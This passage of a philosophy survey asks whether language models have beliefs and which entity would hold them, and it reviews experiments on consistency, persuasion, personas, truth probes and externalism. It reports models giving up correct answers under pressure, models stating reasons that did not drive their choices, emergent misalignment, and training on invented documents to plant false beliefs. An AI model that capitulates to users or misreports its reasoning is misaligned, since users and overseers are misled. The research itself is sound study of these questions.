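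Some critics think all this makes belief, or something close to it, too easy to have. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used fixed rules to turn keywords in a user's messages into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. Congdon feels that language models differ from ELIZA in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly argues that interpretationism itself ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

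The complaint is not a serious problem for Chalmers, who never said that a quasi-desire was a desire. It is more serious for interpretationists, but they can reply that ELIZA's rules predict its behavior much better than curiosity does. Someone who thinks ELIZA is curious will correctly predict that it asks another question, but will wrongly predict that it uses the answers. ELIZA could ask about a user's mother right after being told that she was dead.

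This answer depends on what counts as good prediction. Wilder, a computer scientist, notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. One can also make any behaviour look rational by supposing that the agent has bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. Wilder concludes that the test needs a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, statements and choices should fit together.

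### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder based an experiment on such a standard in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number for a model's degree of belief about something unknown could account for its answers to many different questions.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read what one player could see and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. The remaining cases described social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

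Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale, and once as a choice between ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model decide using its own criteria. Four told it to act above a stated probability, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

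Smolin and Wilder matched the terms so that a rational agent would switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three versions. In one example, a bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. An agent who believes to degree z that the patient has the disease expects to gain 2z − (1 − z) points, which is positive when z is above one third. In the matching prompts, Smolin and Wilder told the model to screen at a probability of 33.3%, or told it that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

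The researchers never observe z, so they call it latent and infer it from the answers. Each yes-or-no answer depends on it through this formula:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes to prompt j. Fitting the formula to the data gives αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt. Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely, and a larger βⱼ makes the switch from no to yes sharper. When the prompt asks for a number, the stated probability can vary from one occasion to the next but must average z. These restrictions matter because a flexible enough formula could in principle encode any set of answers in one number.

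Suppose that a model's degree of belief that a player called Jamie is a werewolf is 0.6. Its stated probability should then be about 0.6. For the bet that wins two points or loses one, let α be 2.08 and β be 3, which are invented values that put the switch at one third. The logit of 0.6 is 0.405, so the logit of accepting is 2.08 + 3 × 0.405 = 3.30, which is a probability of 96%. If β were 1 and α were 0.69, the switch would be in the same place but the choice would be much noisier:

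| Degree of belief (z) | Average stated probability | Chance of accepting the bet, β = 3 | Chance of accepting the bet, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 96% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | over 99% | 95% |

An observer can also infer the model's degree of belief from the bets it accepts and declines. Suppose the model declines this bet but accepts one that wins four points, which it should accept only if its degree of belief is above 20%. Its degree of belief is then probably between 20% and 33%, and its stated probability should fall in that range too.

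Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, or from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. With highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second latent number did not improve the predictions.

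The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the weaker ones were much less predictable. Their answers moved in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and noisily, as in the last column of the table. They were also more sensitive to wording, often needing a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

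The researchers then made the test harder by predicting answers to kinds of prompt the formula had not been fitted on. They fitted it on two of the three versions, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted the bets. They did the same with domains, fitting on two and predicting the third, and finally changed both the version and the domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell significantly for weaker models.

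This is about as direct a test as an interpretationist could ask for, and the strong models pass it, but it is narrow. A kidney-disease calculator connected to a decision rule would also give highly consistent answers about patients, and few people would say it has beliefs. The transfer results distinguish the models from the calculator, which could not be applied to a game of Werewolf. All the decisions were single choices about a yes-or-no unknown, and Smolin and Wilder say future work should test other tasks.

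### Branching a model after it has reasoned

Instances with the same weights should agree about much, though random draws may lead them through different reasoning to different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had each model reason five times about how likely the unknown was, without asking it to settle on a number. They then generated five continuations of each piece of reasoning, asking for a probability in each. This gave 25 answers per case from each model, or 750 per domain.

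About half of the variation among the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model started from. The answers might cluster around 0.7 on one branch of reasoning and around 0.4 on another, although the patient and the model's weights were the same. When the researchers put all 16 prompts to each branch, they could generally predict a branch's answers better from its own other answers than from those of a different branch, though the latter still helped.

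Some patterns therefore hold across all instances of a model, while others hold only within one conversation. An interpretationist has to say which of these two levels the beliefs belong to, because the definition alone doesn't settle it.

### Choices and the reasons models give for them

A strong model's stated probability is a good guide to what it will do, but its account of why it did something is less reliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and to name the attribute that mattered most to their choice. For example, a model might choose which of two drugs would help patients more over five years, given each drug's efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

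They then fitted a formula to each model's choices, giving every attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, the contributions are +1.5 and −1. The formula predicts that the model will choose A, with efficacy as the driver of the choice.

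On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the formula's driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42.0% of cases) than when one attribute was well ahead (11.0%). But in 314 cases of disagreement, the formula was the better guide to what had influenced the choice. Removing the information about the formula's driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for removing the attribute that the model had named.

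Freedman and Toni tested four small models of the 2025 generation, with and without extended reasoning: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. They conclude that the models have at most "superficial beliefs", meaning local priorities that guide their choices but that they can only partly report. The term comes from superficialism, Schwitzgebel's recent label for his own view.

These priorities may not be beliefs. Giving efficacy the most weight could reflect a belief that efficacy does most for patients, but it could also be more like a preference. A model that gives a mistaken account of its reasons can still have beliefs, since people give mistaken accounts too. But the study does undermine the assumption that an interpreter can take a model's explanations at face value. A dispositionalist might say that a model that names safety but chooses by efficacy only partly fits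 the profile of something that thinks safety matters most.

### Beliefs that give way under pressure

A belief that vanished whenever someone objected to it would be of very little use for predicting what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether models' dispositions are stable, and two studies from 2026 tested this by trying to argue models out of correct answers.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models with 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer by repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and the models received these for up to four turns. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again separately and recorded only the yes or no. A model that disagreed in conversation but changed its separate answer would therefore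 count as persuaded.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of changes of answer came at the first persuasive turn. GPT-4o-mini kept its right answers under persuasion 84.0% of the time on general knowledge but only 42.9% of the time on medical questions. Larger models did not always score higher on this measure. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 32.5% across the three subjects, while its 7B version averaged 49.3%. Asking models to state their confidence made them change their answers sooner. Further training on examples of successful persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 98.6%, while the Llama models stayed below 14%.

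All six models belong to the 2024 generation, so these figures are weak evidence about newer ones. The results are also hard to interpret. Some of the messages contained invented statistics, and a rational agent who can't check a statistic may be right to move towards it, especially on a specialised medical question. Giving in to repetition is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues average their main results over the four kinds of appeal, so those results don't separate reasonable deference from simple compliance.

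Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, avoided this problem by giving the models no evidence against the claims they challenged. They were looking for core beliefs, which support so many other beliefs that people protect them even when they can't answer an argument against them. The five falsehoods they used were that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each model began by rejecting the falsehood. The researchers then worked through a script of up to twenty challenges, and said the model had capitulated if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

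In some of the challenges, the user appealed to friendship and trust. In others, the user argued that the model only repeats its training data and can't check any of it, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it was arguing. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave way, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk.

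In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some resisted the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with the arguments. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted in all five domains. In the revised paper, every model eventually gave way, though the most resistant ones did so only after the researchers combined sceptical arguments with criticism of how the models were arguing.

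The scoring was strict, since a model counted as having capitulated at a given turn if it did so in any one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each model gave way or how often it merely suspended judgement, and they didn't try the script on people. They do note that when models gave way, none took the obvious alternative of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument but continuing to believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

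Even taken at face value, the result shows only that these beliefs were not protected as core beliefs should be. People hold many beliefs they would drop as soon as a friend contradicted them, such as where another friend is living. It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their words, so an interpretationist would want to know what else changed. If a model says the Earth is flat and then plans a flight by the usual curved route, "it is humouring the user" predicts its behaviour better than "it believes the Earth is flat". GPT-4o did elaborate on its flat Earth, describing the sun as a lamp circling across a ceiling, but someone playing along would do the same. Indirect tasks like Slocum and colleagues' oven code would help to show whether a model has been persuaded or is pretending.

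### Whether a believer must be able to check

The sceptical argument that moved the most resistant models resembles one that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). His example is a model that replies "Neil Armstrong" when someone asks who first walked on the Moon. In his view, the model is really being asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. The model may encode the right answer, as an encyclopedia does, but Shanahan would not say that it believes the answer in the full sense of the word.

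Shanahan argues that to have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to update them appropriately in response to evidence from that world. This is part of being able to tell truth from falsehood. A bare model has no way to check whether what it produces is true. Without this condition, his argument would rest only on next-token prediction and would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

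Shanahan limits this point to the bare model, and he allows that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a larger system that contains one. Today's chatbots often have tools, so one that says a report is in a folder can search the folder and correct itself if the report is missing. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, which combine a model with a memory and a procedure for planning. In its example, an agent in a simulated town is disposed to act in ways that would bring about a successful Valentine's Day party, given what it has observed. These systems check some of their claims, so Shanahan's strongest reason for denying belief to a bare model does not apply to them in the same way.

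He still has two replies. The first is that the model inside such a system is still a predictor of text, so any beliefs would belong to the whole system. This seems right, but it concerns who has the belief, not whether anyone does. The second is that looking something up does more than change what a person is likely to say, because she already lives in a world she shares with other speakers. This is less convincing as a point about belief in particular. Someone who has learned everything she knows about Burundi from books can have beliefs about Burundi, and can correct them from another book. If her life outside the library matters, it is probably because it connects her words to things, which is a separate question.

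For systems with tools, the harder part of Shanahan's condition is responding "appropriately" to evidence. A system that can search a folder but abandons the result when a user asks it to be vulnerable has access to evidence but doesn't respond to it appropriately. In Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' experiment, Gemma responded to the reliability of a source, as it should, but responded much more to an instruction to defer to the user. In Smolin and Wilder's study, strong models formed consistent estimates from patient profiles and game transcripts, but nobody pressed them to change those estimates. Tools therefore weaken the claim that models can't check their words, but whether a given system meets Shanahan's condition depends on how it handles conflicting evidence.

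### The case for full attribution

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the ordinary sense, not a special, weaker one. They don't derive this from interpretationism or any other theory of mind, and they leave consciousness out of the argument.

Cappelen and Dever start from simple descriptions of what the systems do, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and summarises documents. They hold that these descriptions are literally true, and then rely on ordinary connections between mental capacities. If something reliably answers a question about the capital of France, that is good evidence that it knows the answer, and it also believes what it knows. If it makes a suggestion in order to solve a user's problem, it has an intention and probably a desire. Each connection can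 have exceptions, because the case rests on how the connections support one another.

Many objections have the form "models lack X, and belief requires X", where X might be a body, a connection between words and things, or the ability to update beliefs on evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever answer either that models have X or that belief doesn't require it, often by pointing to people who lack X and still have beliefs. They also argue that inventing facts and reasoning badly don't rule out belief in models, since people do both and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs.

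This argument is useful against critics, who often set conditions for models that they would never apply to a person. Its weakness is in the descriptions it starts from. Shanahan would say that "ChatGPT answered the question" is convenient shorthand, like saying that a calculator knows the square root of 49. Someone in the 1960s could have said just as naturally that ELIZA asked a question. Critics will not accept that ChatGPT "answered" if the word implies a mind. If it means only that suitable words appeared on the screen, the argument needs more support to conclude that ChatGPT knows something.

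Some of that support has to come from experiments, because the connections that Cappelen and Dever rely on are familiar from people and may not all hold for models. People who say that something is 60% likely will usually accept a good bet on it. Smolin and Wilder found much the same in strong models and a looser connection in weak ones. When people explain why they chose something, they are often, but not always, right. In Freedman and Toni's models, the stated reasons were connected to the choices much less strongly than the options' attributes were.

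## Which thing would have the belief: the weights, a persona or a conversation

A sentence such as "ChatGPT believes that the meeting is on Thursday" names a product, but it is unclear which part of the product would have the belief. The same weights may be used in one conversation that contains a memo moving the meeting to Thursday and in another where the only calendar puts it on Tuesday. Within a conversation, the model can also speak as different characters, or personas. Its default persona is a helpful assistant, but a user can ask it to speak as Charles Darwin instead.

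In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things a model does belong to the same mind. They call this the individuation problem. Even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to solve it, because the solution determines whether two conflicting statements come from one believer who has changed its mind or from two who disagree.

### Weights, machines and threads

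The weights are a natural candidate because they store what the model learned in training. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about hot ovens, it used the falsehood in conversations that never mentioned those documents. But the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so on this view the model's beliefs can change only when a developer retrains it. The memo, for example, changes what the chatbot says about the meeting but not what the weights believe.

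Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting this candidate. A model in this sense is an abstract function that could exist without any computer running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing users talk to seems to. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The last reason is the most serious, since the same weights can produce "Thursday" for one user and "Tuesday" for another at the same moment. It has less force for questions that get the same answer in every conversation, such as what the capital of France is.

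The computers that run the model are a worse candidate for holding the belief. Providers spread a conversation over many machines, so one reply may come from New York and the next from Texas. Each machine also handles many conversations at once.

Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. A thread is a series of processing steps. Congdon quotes Chalmers as saying that the steps are linked because each one receives the conversation so far, including the latest message and reply, as its context. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, Chalmers compares this entity to an online shopping cart. The cart is real and a customer can use it, even though many machines may run it. If a user first shows the chatbot the calendar and then the memo, the thread changes its mind. Two threads that have seen different documents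 disagree, as two people might.

Chalmers thinks a thread can survive a change of model. Some services send easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons first, and he counts the whole conversation as one thread. Congdon imagines a service that alternates between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and expects that the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist only at the level of single tokens. Something that lasts for one token seems too short-lived to have beliefs, because a belief has to last long enough to combine with others and affect what happens later.

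The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the companion who seems to persist through a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate event and only a written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is looking for the character inside the model, when it emerges in the conversation between the model and the user. Following Dennett, they argue that a character has beliefs if attributing them gives shorter and better predictions of the conversation than describing how the model works. On this view, several models could sustain one character.

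Keeling and Street recognize that this might count too many things as believers. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, an observer can predict the game from what the queen and the bard want. But the observer does better by attributing minds only to the players, so the characters don't count as believers. Keeling and Street think chatbot characters are different. Their argument therefore depends on there being no equally good explanation in which the model is a player and the character is only a role it plays.

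### What connects one word to the next

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a network passes information between tokens. For every token, the network stores pairs of number lists at each layer, with one list in each pair working as a label and the other holding content. It compares each later token with the stored labels and draws most on the content whose labels match best. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores eight pairs per token in each, so the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 pairs from the previous 100 tokens.

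Some of what the network stores resembles a mental state. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break before the second line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

Because of these connections, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. This view fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that answers on the same branch of reasoning predict each other better than answers on different branches do. It differs from Chalmers's view when the model changes partway through a conversation. Suppose a different model takes over after "His hunger". It receives the words but can't use the stored numbers, which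 are usable only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the text again and may aim for another rhyme, such as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other, so if the second model contradicts the first, the two disagree.

The view is harder to apply when the same model moves to a new machine. Providers usually have the new machine recompute the stored numbers from the transcript instead of transferring them. Since the weights are the same, the results are almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin allow that a new instance may begin by reconstructing its predecessor's states, or that a single instance may continue after an interruption. Birch could reply that the stored numbers contain no extra information if they can all be rebuilt from the transcript and the weights.

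A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that the stored numbers still matter. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as "Aura", Chalmers's name for the kind of conscious companion that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. They shifted the stored numbers for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it. The model must therefore have been relying on the stored numbers as well as the text. The result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it is evidence against Birch's claim that nothing except text connects the steps.

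### When the character changes

The Aura conversation raises a different problem for threads and virtual instances, because a chatbot that denies being conscious at the start may insist that it is conscious by the end, and may also have come to want autonomy. Congdon points out that a single prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, and asks whether the user is then talking to someone else.

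Beckmann and Butlin think a persona may sometimes be the thing that has the belief, because evidence suggests that personas have an identifiable basis in a model's activations. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from the assistant end, with roles such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. In one conversation, the activations drifted away from the assistant end as the model took on a persona called Aura. When the researchers held the activations near that end, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

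Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models settle into a few stable regions of this kind. They find partial evidence for three: the assistant, Aura and a malicious persona. The malicious persona appears in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects too.

On the instance-persona view, a believer is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. This gives each believer a fairly coherent set of beliefs and desires, which is what an interpretationist wants. One objection is based on the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. People usually say that he survived as a changed man, which suggests that a believer can survive a change of persona. A defender can reply that Gage kept his body, and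 that a chatbot has nothing similar to make it the same believer across personas. Memory is a bigger difficulty, because a new believer would begin with access to another believer's mental life. Aura can use everything that the network stored while the assistant was speaking, so if the assistant had read the memo, Aura would know about the meeting.

On the model-persona view, a persona is the same believer in every conversation with a given model. The believer is the set of mechanisms in the running model that produce behaviour when that persona is active. If a user loses her account, opens a new one and gets the same model to speak as Aura again, she would naturally say that she had got Aura back, and on this view she would be right.

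But the assistant persona is also active in both conversations about the meeting, so on this view one believer holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a person can use what she learns today to correct what she thought yesterday, while no information passes between the two conversations. The view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, for which there is little evidence, and the mapping of the space of personas rests mainly on one study, by Lu and colleagues. If training ever removed every persona except the assistant, there would be one believer per model, much as the weights view holds.

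The five candidates classify the same conflicts differently:

| Candidate | Two assistant conversations give different days for the meeting | The assistant denies being conscious, then Aura claims to be, in one conversation | A new model takes over a conversation and contradicts the old one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | One inconsistent believer | One inconsistent believer | Two believers disagree |
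| Thread | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind | One believer changes its mind |
| Virtual instance | Two believers disagree | One believer changes its mind | Two believers disagree |
| Instance-persona | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
| Model-persona | One believer with contradictory beliefs | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |

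### Role-play and the Assistant

Aura's claim to be conscious may not express anyone's belief if the model is only playing a part. Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play, a view that avoids attributing human mental states to the model. An actor who plays a flat-earther doesn't believe the Earth is flat. The character does, but only in the way fictional characters believe things.

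Unlike an actor with one part, a model can, as Shanahan says, role-play a distribution of characters at once. If a user asks a character where she grew up, one random sample may give Leeds and another Lisbon, and before sampling there may be no fact about which she believes. On this view, "the chatbot believes it grew up in Leeds" describes a character the model is still making up.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take the psychology of one character more seriously. In their account, developed at Anthropic, a model learns in pretraining to simulate the people and characters in its training text, much as a novelist does. Posttraining then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is mainly what users talk to. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. On their account,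 if Claude gives a date for the meeting, it expresses the Assistant's belief.

A false statement can then have more than one source. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. Marks and colleagues think a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" probably does so because the network itself does not know the number. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes knowledge, or the lack of it, to the network as well as to the Assistant, so it is hard to use the account without having two candidates for belief.

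Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything behind the Assistant has goals of its own. The network might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. It might contain a simple router that switches personas to serve some goal, or another human-like persona that is playing the Assistant. At the extreme, it might be an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask, which researchers call a shoggoth after a fictional monster. If the operating-system view is right, the Assistant's beliefs are the only ones involved when it speaks. An actor or a shoggoth could hold other beliefs that the Assistant's statements conceal.

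One of their tests suggests that the Assistant's traits can affect more than its own speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the Assistant prefers and one it strongly dislikes. It continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained model it came from usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think such findings settle which view is right.

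A truth probe's readings can also change with the role a model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B scripts in which a chatbot comes to claim consciousness or divine powers, with the chatbot's replies presented as Gemma's own. By the end of the scripts, the probe's readings had reversed on questions about the topic, so that false answers scored as truer than true ones. Its readings on general science stayed roughly the same. The researchers had trained the probe partly on conversations in which a user told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not merely detect which answer the model was likely to give.

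In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science fiction about similar subjects had a much weaker effect. Lampinen, Shanahan and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play, not changes of belief. The flips support this interpretation if there is only one believer, since nobody changes their mind at every turn. Someone who counts each persona as a believer could answer that there are two believers and neither changes its mind.

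### Playing Darwin and believing what Darwin believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model treats as true. They used personas of ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with 120 false statements, on the same topics, that the person would have rejected. A model that had only become worse at recognising falsehoods would treat both kinds alike.

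They induced the personas in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the character's identity, period, style and knowledge. The second put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the context window, without giving the person's name. The other two changed the weights. One trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The other, Open Character Training, started with a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and trained the model first on responses that followed that description and then on the character's reflections about itself.

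The models played their parts well. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the person it was playing every time with a system prompt, and 98.4% of the time after training on in-character answers. Sturgeon and colleagues then applied truth probes, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also ran two behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. In one, they made the model assert a claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

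For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, which they had produced by training on bad medical advice. The results for Llama were:

| Kind of training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Answers that relied on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

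The first two rows concern the personas' false beliefs. In the last row, the probe score covers statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while the behavioural results cover a wider range of falsehoods.

System prompts and biographical facts also changed the probe scores very little. The personas had some selective effect, since scores fell less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for the matched falsehoods. But after training on in-character answers, the believed falsehoods scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the person would have accepted.

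The models trained on in-character answers defended those truths 64.9% of the time, so they weren't just giving in to any challenge. They often took back a false claim while still speaking as the character. This is good evidence that a model can say what Darwin believed without treating it as true. It also suggests that these characters resemble the queen and the bard. An observer who attributes Darwin's beliefs to the chatbot will predict its first answer, but one who thinks an assistant is playing Darwin will also predict the retraction.

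Emergent misalignment looks less like pretending. The misaligned Llama model defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). The probe scores also moved much further, though their rise of 0.28 covers only about a quarter of the distance from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. They use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and behaviour together.

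Open Character Training is harder to classify. It made Llama defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, with less than half the rise in probe score. An interpretationist would judge mainly by behaviour and might say that this Darwin persona believes in the aether. A representationalist would want to know why the inner state had changed so little.

The small effect of role-play doesn't directly contradict the findings of Lampinen and colleagues, whose scripts were largely about what the chatbot was. A chatbot's answers about its own nature may depend more on which character is speaking than its answers about physics do. The two studies also used different models and read the activations at different points.

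### Teaching a model what its persona believes

Darwin is an optional role, but developers train a model to play the assistant. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether the model merely predicts this character or has the character's beliefs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents that described Qwen3 as holding a false belief. In one version, the documents said that Qwen3 wrongly believes that lipoic acid is not a cofactor (a chemical helper) for a particular enzyme.

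If the model predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the error when it speaks as Qwen3 and get the chemistry right when it speaks as another assistant. If there is nothing separate from the persona, the model should give the right answer under any name, because it has learned the truth and tends to be helpful. The researchers used system prompts to tell the model it was Qwen3, tell it that it was Claude, or ask it to role-play Qwen3, and compared these with using no system prompt.

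Under every prompt, the model said that Qwen3 believed the falsehood. It was more likely to assert the falsehood as true when told it was Qwen3, and most likely when asked to role-play Qwen3. This supports the prediction hypothesis, but the effect was moderate, and much smaller for falsehoods that could hurt a user, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the context window instead of training on them, the model learned what Qwen3 supposedly believed but didn't adopt the belief.

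The researchers also taught the model that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024, along with facts from 2025. A model that faithfully predicted Qwen3 should have said that it didn't know these facts. The trained model declined to answer only 5% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen3 and 17% when asked to role-play Qwen3, compared with 2% when the prompt called it Claude. The researchers conclude that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor, but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

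The model may also have taken the prompt "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as Qwen3 reportedly does, and the researchers couldn't rule this out. Either way, the model made the claim about lipoic acid more often when it spoke as Qwen3, even though the documents had taught it that the claim was false. Someone who saw only such an answer could easily mistake an error made in character for a gap in what the network had learned.

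## How a model's states could be about things outside its text

A claim about lipoic acid is false only if the words "lipoic acid" refer to a particular chemical. Qwen3's only contact with that chemical has been through text, so it isn't obvious how anything inside the model could be about the chemical itself. The same puzzle arises for people, who talk about many things they have never seen and couldn't recognise. Externalists hold that what a person's words and beliefs are about depends partly on facts outside that person, while internalists hold that it depends only on facts inside the person.

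### Twin Earth and the patient with arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, used a science-fiction example to argue for externalism about words. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid they call "water" tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes, but it is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing there, but after analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

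Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and inner speech. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" already referred to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ, although neither man could have told the two liquids apart. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. Finding out which liquids those are may take a long scientific investigation. So later chemists discovered what "water" had referred to all along, without changing its meaning.

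Suppose somebody hands the Oscar of 1750 a glass of XYZ without telling him what it is, and he believes there is water in it. His belief is false. If his duplicate looked at the same glass and had a thought he would express in the same words, the duplicate would be right. The two beliefs therefore seem to have different contents, even though the two men are alike inside.

Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental*, argued about beliefs directly, and replaced the chemistry with a community's use of a word. His argument has three steps:

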